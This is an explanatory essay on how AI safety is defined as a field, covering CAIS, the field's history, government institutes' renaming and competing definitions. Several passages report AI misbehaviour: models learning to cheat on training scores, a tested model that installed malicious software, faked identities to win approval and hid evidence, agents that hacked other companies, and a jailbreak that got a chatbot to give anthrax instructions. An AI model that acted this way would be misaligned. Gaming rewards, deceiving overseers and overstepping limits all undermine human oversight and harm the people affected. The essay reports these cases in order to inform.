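# Defining AI safety as a research field, and how its research, fieldbuilding and advocacy differ

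## What AI safety work is and who does it

AI safety is the field of research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. People also use the name for a community that fears an AI catastrophe, and more loosely for any effort to make the arrival of advanced AI go well. *What is AI Safety?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives a fairly typical short definition, in which the field aims for systems that behave reliably and cause no harm. The definition covers accidents (such as errors), misuse (such as fraud and cyberattacks) and loss of human control over systems that pursue goals in unsafe ways. Some people who work on these problems write papers, while others teach, hand out money, run conference venues or lobby legislators.

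The mission of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, is to reduce the risks that AI poses to society at large. Its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, lists three means: safety research, "building the field of AI safety researchers" and advocacy for safety standards.

CAIS's research includes CheatBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) released in September 2026. It tests for reward gaming, in which an AI agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. CAIS says in *AI Safety Research* that it does not pursue projects that make a model safer only by making it more generally capable. But its publications also include an index of how much remote work AI can automate and a paper on measuring the "functional wellbeing" of AI models, and people in the field could reasonably disagree about whether either is safety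 research.

To build the field, CAIS runs the AI and Society Fellowship, a three-month research programme on how advanced AI affects society. It also gives researchers free access to a cluster of powerful computers, according to *Work overview*. *About us* lists about 20 research labs using the cluster, 170 research papers across CAIS's programmes and 300 students trained in technical AI safety. These are CAIS's own figures, and they measure output rather than improvements in safety.

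CAIS's best-known advocacy work is its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which over 700 researchers and public figures have signed. A separate body, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, does the lobbying, and its US tax status permits this as a main activity. The fund's priorities include American chip manufacturing and preventing malicious use of AI. One of its projects, described in *Joining the ASAP Coalition*, supports two US senators who want to make American science ten times faster by 2030.

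### The basic terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers or users intend. This is difficult because of how developers build these systems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that programmers write the control structure of ordinary software explicitly, whereas a machine-learning system acquires its own through training and stores it in numerical weights that people cannot readily interpret. In one alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. Paul Christiano, who co-invented the method, now warns about its limits. In a lecture series that Wiblin (2026) summarises in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argued that current training produces models that chase high scores and increasingly cheat to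 get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual AI example is a takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people. That would count even if nobody died, provided humanity could never recover control of its future. Christiano put the chance at about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This is a personal judgement, and other informed people give very different numbers.

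AI governance covers the rules, institutions and policies that steer how people build and use AI, as well as the study of them. In the White House accord of September 2026, for example, technology companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord's standards are voluntary.

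EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines fieldbuilding as interventions that grow, shape or improve AI safety "as an intellectual community". The CAIS textbook and online course *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* is one example. A sociological study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, identifies four ways the community developed and passed on its ideas: online community-building (career advice and web forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

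Grantmaking means deciding which people and projects receive a funder's money. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund was offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI companies inspect each other.

Platform work is building and running the forums, workspaces, tools and venues that others in the field use. One example is Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California. Zvi mentions in *AI #188* that it was about to host The Curve, an AI conference. The CAIS computing cluster would also fit here, although CAIS classifies it as field-building.

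Advocacy aims to change a decision by the public, a government or a company, rather than to produce knowledge. For example, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, was a central figure behind SB 53, California's law on transparency for the most advanced AI models.

### How the field grew

People worried about the dangers of advanced AI before AI safety became a research field. In a 1960 essay discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the catastrophe of machine dominance would come closer as machines became more capable. Later writers developed the idea of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, trace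 the research field to this concern that AI could endanger society as a whole. Nerlich (2024), in *AI safety*, identifies 2015 as the year public discussion accelerated. That year, prominent researchers and business leaders signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for more safety research, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to give machine-learning researchers specific problems to work on, which an open letter does not do. They limited the paper to accidents, cases where a designer has an objective in mind and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. They picked five problems that they considered ready for experiments and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

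| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | Disables its own vision, so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | Has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, with little chance to ask |
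| Safe exploration | Learning by trial and error includes dangerous trials | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Applies office habits on a factory floor |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", for example, considers how to stop a robot from causing side effects such as breaking a vase. A designer cannot list in advance everything the robot should leave alone, so one option is to penalise change in general. A naive penalty is the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the environment's current state sᵢ and its initial state s₀, but this gives the robot a reason to resist all change, including changes that people make. A better penalty compares the future under the robot's actual behaviour with the future in which it does nothing. This is also flawed, because doing nothing can be dangerous when the robot is halfway through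 carrying a heavy box.

Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising influence itself, measured by a quantity called empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's possible actions carry about the future state of its surroundings. By this measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts for at most one bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. Empowerment captures how precise the agent's control is but misses the size of the consequences. None of these proposals solved the problem, and the researchers did not claim otherwise. Their paper turned a broad fear into specific questions that could show where a proposal fails.

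In their 2016 agenda, Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios about superintelligence were unnecessary for discussing accidents and tended to invite imprecise speculation. They supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economics but treated it as separate. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* compares this agenda with a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, which widened the list of problems to include monitoring and the safety of the larger setting in which a system operates, including cybersecurity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original problems with real-world cases to look for aspects that existing frameworks handle badly.

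Three of the six people who wrote the 2016 paper worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI, and much of the field moved into similar companies over the following years. Cost was probably one reason. Less than a decade ago, a university group could train a language model on a handful of graphics chips, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. But OpenAI made the breakthrough that led to GPT, and the leading models soon cost more than academic groups could afford. Anyone who wanted to study the most capable systems from the inside had a reason to join the companies that built them. Dario Amodei, one of the six, went on to OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. According to Dean and colleagues, the field still had no independent conference in 2021, and its researchers met at workshops attached to the large machine-learning conferences.

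Governments joined the field in November 2023, when Britain held a summit on AI safety and set up an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names amid a continuing dispute over the word. The British one, now the AI Security Institute, tests advanced models before release and passes its findings to the developers, but it cannot approve or ban a model, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. In one test, an Anthropic model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to win approval for its actions and tried to hide the evidence, reportedly without specific instructions to do any of this. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

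By late 2026, AI safety had drawn the attention of heads of government. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. Amodei called for companies to pace the development of new models, and Altman and Musk backed him, while President Trump dismissed the concerns. In November, OpenAI was letting outside evaluators work inside the company, an arrangement that Zvi called "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195*. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the same issue advertised a protest at the company. By early December, Amodei had published a second essay on pacing, which included five elements he wants in AI legislation, according to Zvi in *AI #197*.

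In June, officials told the American AI-testing unit to stop publishing its assessments, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November the unit had no permanent leader, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Britain's institute depends on access that foreign companies grant voluntarily. After reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, a minister confirmed in October that testing of the latest generation was under way, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

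### Who employs the people

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers alongside the people who build the models. Universities host groups such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which is unrelated to CAIS and whose work includes mathematical methods for verifying that systems are safe. Non-profits range from CAIS, which runs many programmes, to the Alignment Research Center, which concentrates on theory. Several countries besides Britain and the United States have government institutes. Australia's institute agreed in May 2026 to share research with its British counterpart, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Campaign groups such as Encode employ lawyers and organisers, and need not employ researchers.

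People often move between these employers. Christiano was at Berkeley when he co-wrote the 2016 paper. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was head of safety at the US government's testing unit from 2024 to 2026. He now leads the Alignment Research Center, advises the government unit and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Calvin worked at the CAIS Action Fund and the Senate Judiciary Committee before joining Encode. Researchers at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, argue that this spread across industry, academia and policy organisations ensures the community keeps a voice in debates about AI. It also means that the people who test a company's models, advise its regulators and oversee its conduct may be former colleagues, and one person may occasionally hold more than one of these roles.

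### What depends on the definition

Whether a researcher counts as working on AI safety can depend on the definition used. One example is a researcher who studies whether software used in pretrial detention treats racial groups unequally. In *What Is AI Safety?*, philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a simple definition, the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This researcher's project meets that definition. Under the Catastrophic Conception, on which the field exclusively or mainly concerns catastrophic harm from future systems, the project is outside the field or at best on its margin. Dean and colleagues treat fair machine learning as a separate subfield with its own conference and research culture. The choice of definition can affect whether a safety team considers hiring the researcher,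 whether a foundation funds the work from its safety budget, and whether a headcount of the field includes them.

The definition also affects which experts people listen to. Nerlich points out that trains, medicine and finance all have their own AI safety questions, and presumably their own experts, yet the experts who get public attention are those who connect AI safety with existential risk.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up its AI Safety Consortium so that companies, universities and other organisations could advise on how to measure AI safety, and it grew to about 280 members. In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name, citing the group's "newly expanded goals", which include AI innovation and adoption (The National, *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name*, 2026). NIST invited new members on a first-come, first-served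 basis and required existing ones to sign an amendment accepting the changes (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). The consortium's six task groups still cover testing, bias, and chemical and biological security, among other subjects. It is hard to tell from outside whether its advice has changed, because NIST has not published records of its meetings.

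## How the meaning of "safety" in AI has changed

Researchers were using "safety" in different senses well before NIST removed the word from its consortium's name, and they disagree about which sense came first.

### Two histories of the word

David Krueger, a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, belongs to a community that fears AI could cause human extinction. By his account, that community adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 to make its concerns look more legitimate. Under that name, the subject also included ordinary engineering problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger gives "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example of this broadening. He thinks the rebranding partly succeeded. Yarin Gal, his colleague at the institute, for example, described his own field as AI safety but not as "AI existential safety". People in Krueger's community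 had popularised that term because they found "AI safety" had become too diluted.

Some people also spoke of "short-term" and "long-term" safety, a distinction Krueger dislikes because it assumes that extinction is a distant problem. Others used "alignment" for the problem of stopping a superintelligent system from going rogue. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "alignment" had overtaken "safety" as the name for technical work on existential risk. He now thinks "AI safety" has come back as shorthand for existential safety, although people also use it for a wider set of concerns.

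*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes the original meaning of "safety" from safety science, the discipline behind safety rules in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Engineers can rarely remove all risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable for a particular use. A machine that might cause a brain injury could be unsafe by this definition, while software that treats job applicants unfairly would traditionally have been a side issue at most. If this is the original meaning, extinction and social injustice were both added later.

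Fearnley and Habli give three reasons for starting with safety science's definition of safety. Many writers treat AI safety as an extension of safety science (the Engineering Conception is one version of this view). International standards for electrical equipment and cars already use the definition. Safety scientists also broadly agree on what "safety" means, which makes later changes in its meaning easier to see.

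### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the way words about harm come to cover more over time. One of his examples is "bullying", which in the 1970s meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. People later applied the word to adults at work and to behaviour online. This extension to new kinds of thing is called horizontal creep. People also applied it to unintentional or one-off acts, an example of vertical creep, in which a word extends to milder things.

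Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has crept in both directions in AI. Horizontally, it now covers systemic injustice, such as hiring or lending software that disadvantages people because of their race or gender. The discussion paper for Britain's 2023 summit sorted AI risks into misuse, loss of control and societal harms, which included bias and disruption to labour markets. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, used a wider scheme that included poor labour practices at AI developers' suppliers. The other horizontal addition is extinction, which Fearnley and Habli count as a new kind of harm partly because it raises worries about whether humanity could still shape its own future, as well as about how many people would die.

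The vertical creep mostly concerns health. Safety engineers have traditionally looked at death, physical injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. Some AI researchers now want safety tests to measure a chatbot's effect on its users' emotional wellbeing, and others want to test for offensive language. Fearnley and Habli think changes in the technology explain much of this. A chatbot, unlike a power station's control system, can become a lonely person's main companion. They also point out that an effect that is minor for most people can be serious for a vulnerable user.

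They see two benefits in the wider meaning. The first is better risk management, because a team that checks only the data and the model will miss harms that depend on who uses the system and where. The second is more specific safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and the practice began in Britain's nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. If "safety" can mean many things, developers have to spell out which harms they considered, how they reduced them and for whom. This second benefit seems less secure, because a vague definition also lets developers choose the harms that are easiest to rule out.

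The drawbacks of this broadening include disputes within the field, too much work for one discipline, and vagueness. After the 2023 summit, John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's institute for ethics in AI, complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Other researchers who work on safe AI object to including extinction because they do not want to align themselves with effective altruism or longtermism, the movements most closely associated with that concern. Fearnley and Habli also warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the broadening has been good or bad overall.

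### Whether the two histories conflict

The two accounts mostly describe different communities. Krueger traces the phrase "AI safety" through one group of people who knew each other. Fearnley and Habli compare how engineers use "safety" with how people now use it about AI, and acknowledge in a footnote that part of the change comes from moving between those two settings. Both accounts can be right about what the community they describe meant.

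The two accounts do conflict over which concern came first. Krueger says extinction was the original concern and self-driving cars came later, while Fearnley and Habli say the reverse. The dates favour Krueger, at least for the phrase "AI safety". The statements about extinction that Fearnley and Habli quote come from 2020 or later, and their paper does not count how often people used the word in each sense over time. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace the field's early concerns to discussions of hypothetical superintelligence in the mid-2000s. "Creep" may therefore be a misleading description of how "safety" came to include extinction, since a separate community seems to have arrived with that meaning already, but it fits the extension to emotional wellbeing better.

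Krueger's account has weaknesses too, since it is one participant's recollection and he presents the motive as his own view. Amodei and colleagues gave a different reason for setting superintelligence aside in 2016: extreme scenarios invited imprecise speculation. But a paper written for intellectual reasons can still make a field look more respectable.

### The dispute over broadening

By early 2024, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, had held a panel on what AI safety should include. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) collected views from both sides of the argument.

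Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, wants separate names for preventing AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly. He argues that these are different problems, and that people usually think better about different problems when they keep them apart. He also said that most people working on AI bias have been scornful of extinction risk, and guessed that they broaden every term for anti-extinction work in order to stop that work. His argument for separate names doesn't depend on that guess.

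Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, favors the wider meaning. In a 2023 article in *Science*, she and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued that when advanced digital technologies go unchecked, people use them to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy, so making AI safe has to include protecting those values. Nelson also disputes that anyone is broadening the word. She told Albergotti that academic researchers and companies' trust-and-safety teams had always defined it broadly, and that Britain's institute was trying to narrow it to technical issues with future systems.

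The historical part of Nelson's case looks weaker than the moral part. Albergotti reports that people working on bias and surveillance until recently saw themselves as working in entirely separate fields from people worried about catastrophe. And the British institute's own list of "safety-relevant properties", which Fearnley and Habli quote, included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. But Nelson could be wrong about the history and still be right that a government should protect people from these harms.

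Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of a name. Yudkowsky wants a name that identifies a research problem, while Nelson wants one that sets the scope of public protection. A government could use "safety" as a broad heading and name each problem separately under it. This would give both of them most of what they ask for, but it would not settle who gets the money and attention.

Albergotti prefers the narrower meaning. He compares AI safety with the US workplace safety regulator, which protects people from physical harm and would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers. He also feared that questions such as the ethnicity of people in AI-generated images would draw safety work on biological weapons into partisan fights. Krueger thinks something like this happened, and that the Trump administration and technology interests equated safety with "wokeness"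 to dismiss it. But a narrower meaning might not have helped much. According to Hindustan Times, President Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", and the recent concerns he dismissed included loss of control.

### Safety and security

"Security" has a narrower meaning in engineering. Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

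- **Accidental damage.** Alice attaches a checksum, S = CRC(m), which is a short number calculated from the message. Bob receives a message m′ and checks whether CRC(m′) = S. If noise on the line has changed the message, the numbers will almost always differ.
- **Deliberate tampering.** An attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum to match, so Bob notices nothing. Alice therefore sends S = MAC(m, k), a code that also depends on a secret key k. The attacker doesn't have the key and can't produce a matching code.

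A checksum protects data against noise but not against an intelligent opponent. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but easy to hack, and a medical AI can be well protected against data theft but still give biased advice. Lin and colleagues think safety and security need different tools and often different experts, so funders and regulators should know which one they are dealing with. They accept that using "safety" broadly can help public discussion, as in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which includes malicious use.

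Safety and security are hard to separate when one kind of failure causes the other. If an attacker hijacks a car and crashes it, a security breach has caused a safety failure. A safety problem can also create a security problem, since an attacker can exploit a model's predictable biases to spread disinformation. Measures that help with one can hurt the other. For example, making a model more transparent helps developers find faults, but it may also show attackers where the model is weak.

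Misuse is harder to classify as a safety or security problem. If someone asks a model with no safeguards to help plan a cyberattack and it complies, the harm is deliberate, but nobody has attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations. Whether the harm counts as "unintended" depends on whether the developer's or the user's intention matters, and the definitions don't specify which. If the user had tricked a model into ignoring its safeguards, Lin and colleagues would call that a security problem.

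The AI agents that hacked other companies in 2026 are also hard to classify as either a safety or a security problem. The developers did not intend the break-ins, so for them these were safety failures, but the victims faced an intrusion and needed the usual defences against one. Yet Lin and colleagues' examples of adversaries are all people or organisations, such as criminals, states and malicious insiders. In the White House accord, companies addressed both safety and security by promising to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted by Hindustan Times.

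### How government institutes dropped the word

| Date | Old name | New name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute (US) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
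| May 2026 | AI Safety Consortium (US) | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI (US) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

Britain's institute seems to have changed its work least. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four of its experts getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. The institute's roughly 100 employees have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. In spring 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model.

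The AI Security Institute still gives its aim as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". Its featured research includes a study of how AI models persuade people, and persuasion was on the original list of safety-relevant properties. None of the three featured items is about bias, but three items are too few to show that the institute has abandoned the subject. Much of the institute's work is about protecting the public from what people could do with AI, so "security" in its name differs from the sense that Lin and colleagues prefer, which is protecting an AI system from attackers. The institute's link with security policy is fairly close. In September 2026 its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

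Access to models has probably mattered more to the institute than its name. In October the Trump administration dropped its request that American developers withhold new models from the institute, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The international network launched in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. Its founding statement, ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), said it aimed to advance AI safety and help governments understand risks and minimise harm. A year later the members chose a new name that describes their method, measurement, but not their purpose. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of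 AI development. The network's work since then would also have fitted the old name. It has met in Seoul and produced a document on good practice in testing AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

In the United States the stated priorities changed more. When the Commerce Department renamed its institute in 2025, it complained that national security had served as cover for "censorship and regulations", as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The original institute's remit had run from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, according to Albergotti. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the new centre:

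- spreading the use of AI through the US economy
- shaping international conditions to favour American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only the last two are close to safety or security in the engineering sense, and none of the five mentions harm to the public.

The second American renaming followed an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump called the old term "a fake word", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order keeps the government's existing definition of AI, so it covers the same technology, as Space.com reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The new term is confusing because researchers already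 use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense.

The American centre kept testing models under both new names. By June 2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their systems before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and it dismissed a director within days of hiring him in April 2026, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The next director resigned after a few months.

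The clearest change is that the public can no longer count on seeing what the centre's own tests found. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems work. The centre still publishes guidance on testing methods. In November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using AI.

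## Three definitions of the research field compared

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, rather than tracing the history of the phrase. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering, which means deciding what a concept is for and then choosing or redesigning it for that purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a field's boundaries influence what researchers read, whom they work with, and who gets funded and heard. They defend the Safety Conception against two narrower rivals, the Catastrophic Conception and the Engineering Conception.

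### The definitions and the texts behind them

The Safety Conception includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. It therefore covers harm that occurs before anyone uses a system, such as harm to the workers who process its training data. The size of the harm does not matter, so work on racist chatbot output belongs to the field as much as work on extinction. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, gives safety a similarly broad definition, the absence of harm to people or the environment from a system's outcomes.

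Some ethical research on AI still falls outside the Safety Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude research on who may legitimately exercise power through AI, which they think is not naturally a question about harm. They also exclude work that seeks justice for people an AI system has already harmed, and work on using AI to help people flourish, such as through new forms of political representation. In their view, AI safety research mostly assumes that some outcome is harmful and that people can measure it, so a scholar who disputes whether fairness can be measured is often not doing AI safety research. A project with several aims can belong to several fields.

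The Catastrophic Conception appears as a working rule in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition*. Two kinds of work count under this rule:

- analysis of how AI would most probably cause an existential catastrophe, and of what research could reduce that risk
- technical research that could, if it succeeded, help bring the risk down to extremely low levels

Interpretability research, which studies how a model internally turns inputs into outputs, counts only "to the extent that" it helps people judge whether a system could cause such a catastrophe in unfamiliar situations. The definition does not automatically include work on preventing self-driving car crashes or racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending, but such work could qualify as part of a coherent plan to apply the results to existential risk.

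The institute uses the name "AI existential safety", so it doesn't claim to cover all of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would still object, because they oppose any separate discipline that deals only with existential risk from advanced AI, whatever its name.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines machine-learning (ML) safety more loosely, as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite this as an example of the Catastrophic Conception and say that "long-tail" roughly means "catastrophic". That looks like a misreading, because the paper uses "long-tail" for rare and unusual events. Its examples include a stop sign printed on a shirt and the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value. A car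 that misreads a stop sign can kill people without threatening civilisation. The definition is better evidence that some researchers put long-term risks first than that they exclude everything else.

On the Engineering Conception, a project belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is and recommend ways to reduce the overall risk. The definition has to include these methods, because if it required only the shared aim of reducing harm, it would be the same as the Safety Conception.

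It is less clear who holds this view. Harding and Kirk-Giannini attribute it to a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, and Fearnley and Habli also read that paper as placing AI safety research entirely within safety science. But in the passage Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, Weidinger and colleagues describe their approach only as "inspired by" system safety, and they want it to help ethics and safety researchers coordinate. Fearnley and Habli also cite a 2022 paper by Dobbe, who wants developers to keep applying the lessons of safety science, but that position doesn't imply that philosophers are outside the field.

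### Four projects under each definition

| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias audit of software that predicts reoffending | In, if it aims to reduce discrimination | Out, unless it is part of a plan to reduce catastrophic risk | In, if the auditors use safety-engineering methods |
| Interpretability study of a current language model | In, if it aims to reduce harm | In, as far as it bears on catastrophic risk | Probably in |
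| Philosophical paper on whether AI systems would seek power | In | In | Out |
| Proposal to license models trained with very large amounts of computing power | In | In, if it aims to prevent catastrophe | Out, according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini |

The licensing proposal is the hardest to classify. It is neither technical research nor an analysis of how a catastrophe might happen, so it may not qualify under the Future of Life Institute's wording even if extinction is its author's only concern. The philosophical paper may likewise not qualify under the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues, because it isn't ML research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini may be too quick to exclude licensing from engineering. Safety engineering as they describe it includes recommending ways to reduce a system's overall risk, and a licence could be one of those ways.

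### What people profess and what they do

Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people think they are applying when they use a word (the manifest concept) from the one that determines how they use it (the operative concept). They think many AI safety researchers would agree with the Safety Conception if asked, but often speak and act as though it were false. Wikipedia's entry, for example, defines the field by accidents, misuse and other harm, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. The stated reason for the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss technical work, is mainly the danger of powerful misaligned AI.

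Most of this evidence comes from introductions and mission statements, which show how people describe the field but are a fairly weak guide to how they hire or fund. Companies' safety frameworks are better evidence because they set out when a company has to act. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats racism, reports that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Most do not require a company to act on racial discrimination. NVIDIA's requires an ethics committee to review unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's also covers discriminatory outcomes.

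The same gap may appear in work by one of the Safety Conception's defenders. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, define AI safety as an interdisciplinary field focused on mitigating harm from AI systems. Their abstract lists ethical AI, interpretability, the supervision of systems more capable than their designers, and corrigibility (roughly, designing systems that people can correct or shut down), but not privacy or misinformation. They chose topics to which philosophers can contribute most, so the omission is weak evidence of a gap. Still, researchers can easily adopt a broad definition while keeping a familiar agenda.

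### The case for the Safety Conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a definition to explain why typical AI safety projects belong to one field and to help reduce the harm AI systems cause.

The Safety Conception includes both a philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power and an engineer who builds software to flag unusual inputs. Their work seems to have little in common, but on this definition both are trying to prevent harm from AI. The Engineering Conception leaves out the philosopher, and the Catastrophic Conception leaves out much of the engineer's work, because most technical research consists of experiments on current models and has no special connection with catastrophe.

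Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that harms of very different sizes can have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Researchers who study only one of these harms may miss the shared cause.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that no narrower definition could explain the field better. For instance, the line that Lin and colleagues draw between safety and security would exclude research on resisting attacks from AI safety, although Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat it as central to the field. A broader definition would also fail, because it would add projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and it is hard to see what would then unite the field.

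For the second purpose, they imagine three research communities. In the "Safe Scenario", people rank projects by how much harm they expect each to prevent, and politicians consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", only catastrophic harm from future systems counts, and in the "Engineering Scenario", only engineering methods count. Both restrictions automatically rank some useful projects lower, and the experts working on those projects lose their say in policy.

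Another drawback of the Catastrophic Scenario is that a researcher who experiments on a current model has to argue that the results will also apply to future ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that mostly researchers who already accept the Catastrophic Conception will bother to make this argument, so the requirement works as gatekeeping. They also worry that companies could engage in safety-washing by talking about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

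They therefore recommend that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that research on social harm appear at the same conferences as research on catastrophe. They also recommend that funders of AI safety consider projects that never mention existential risk.

### What safety researchers publish

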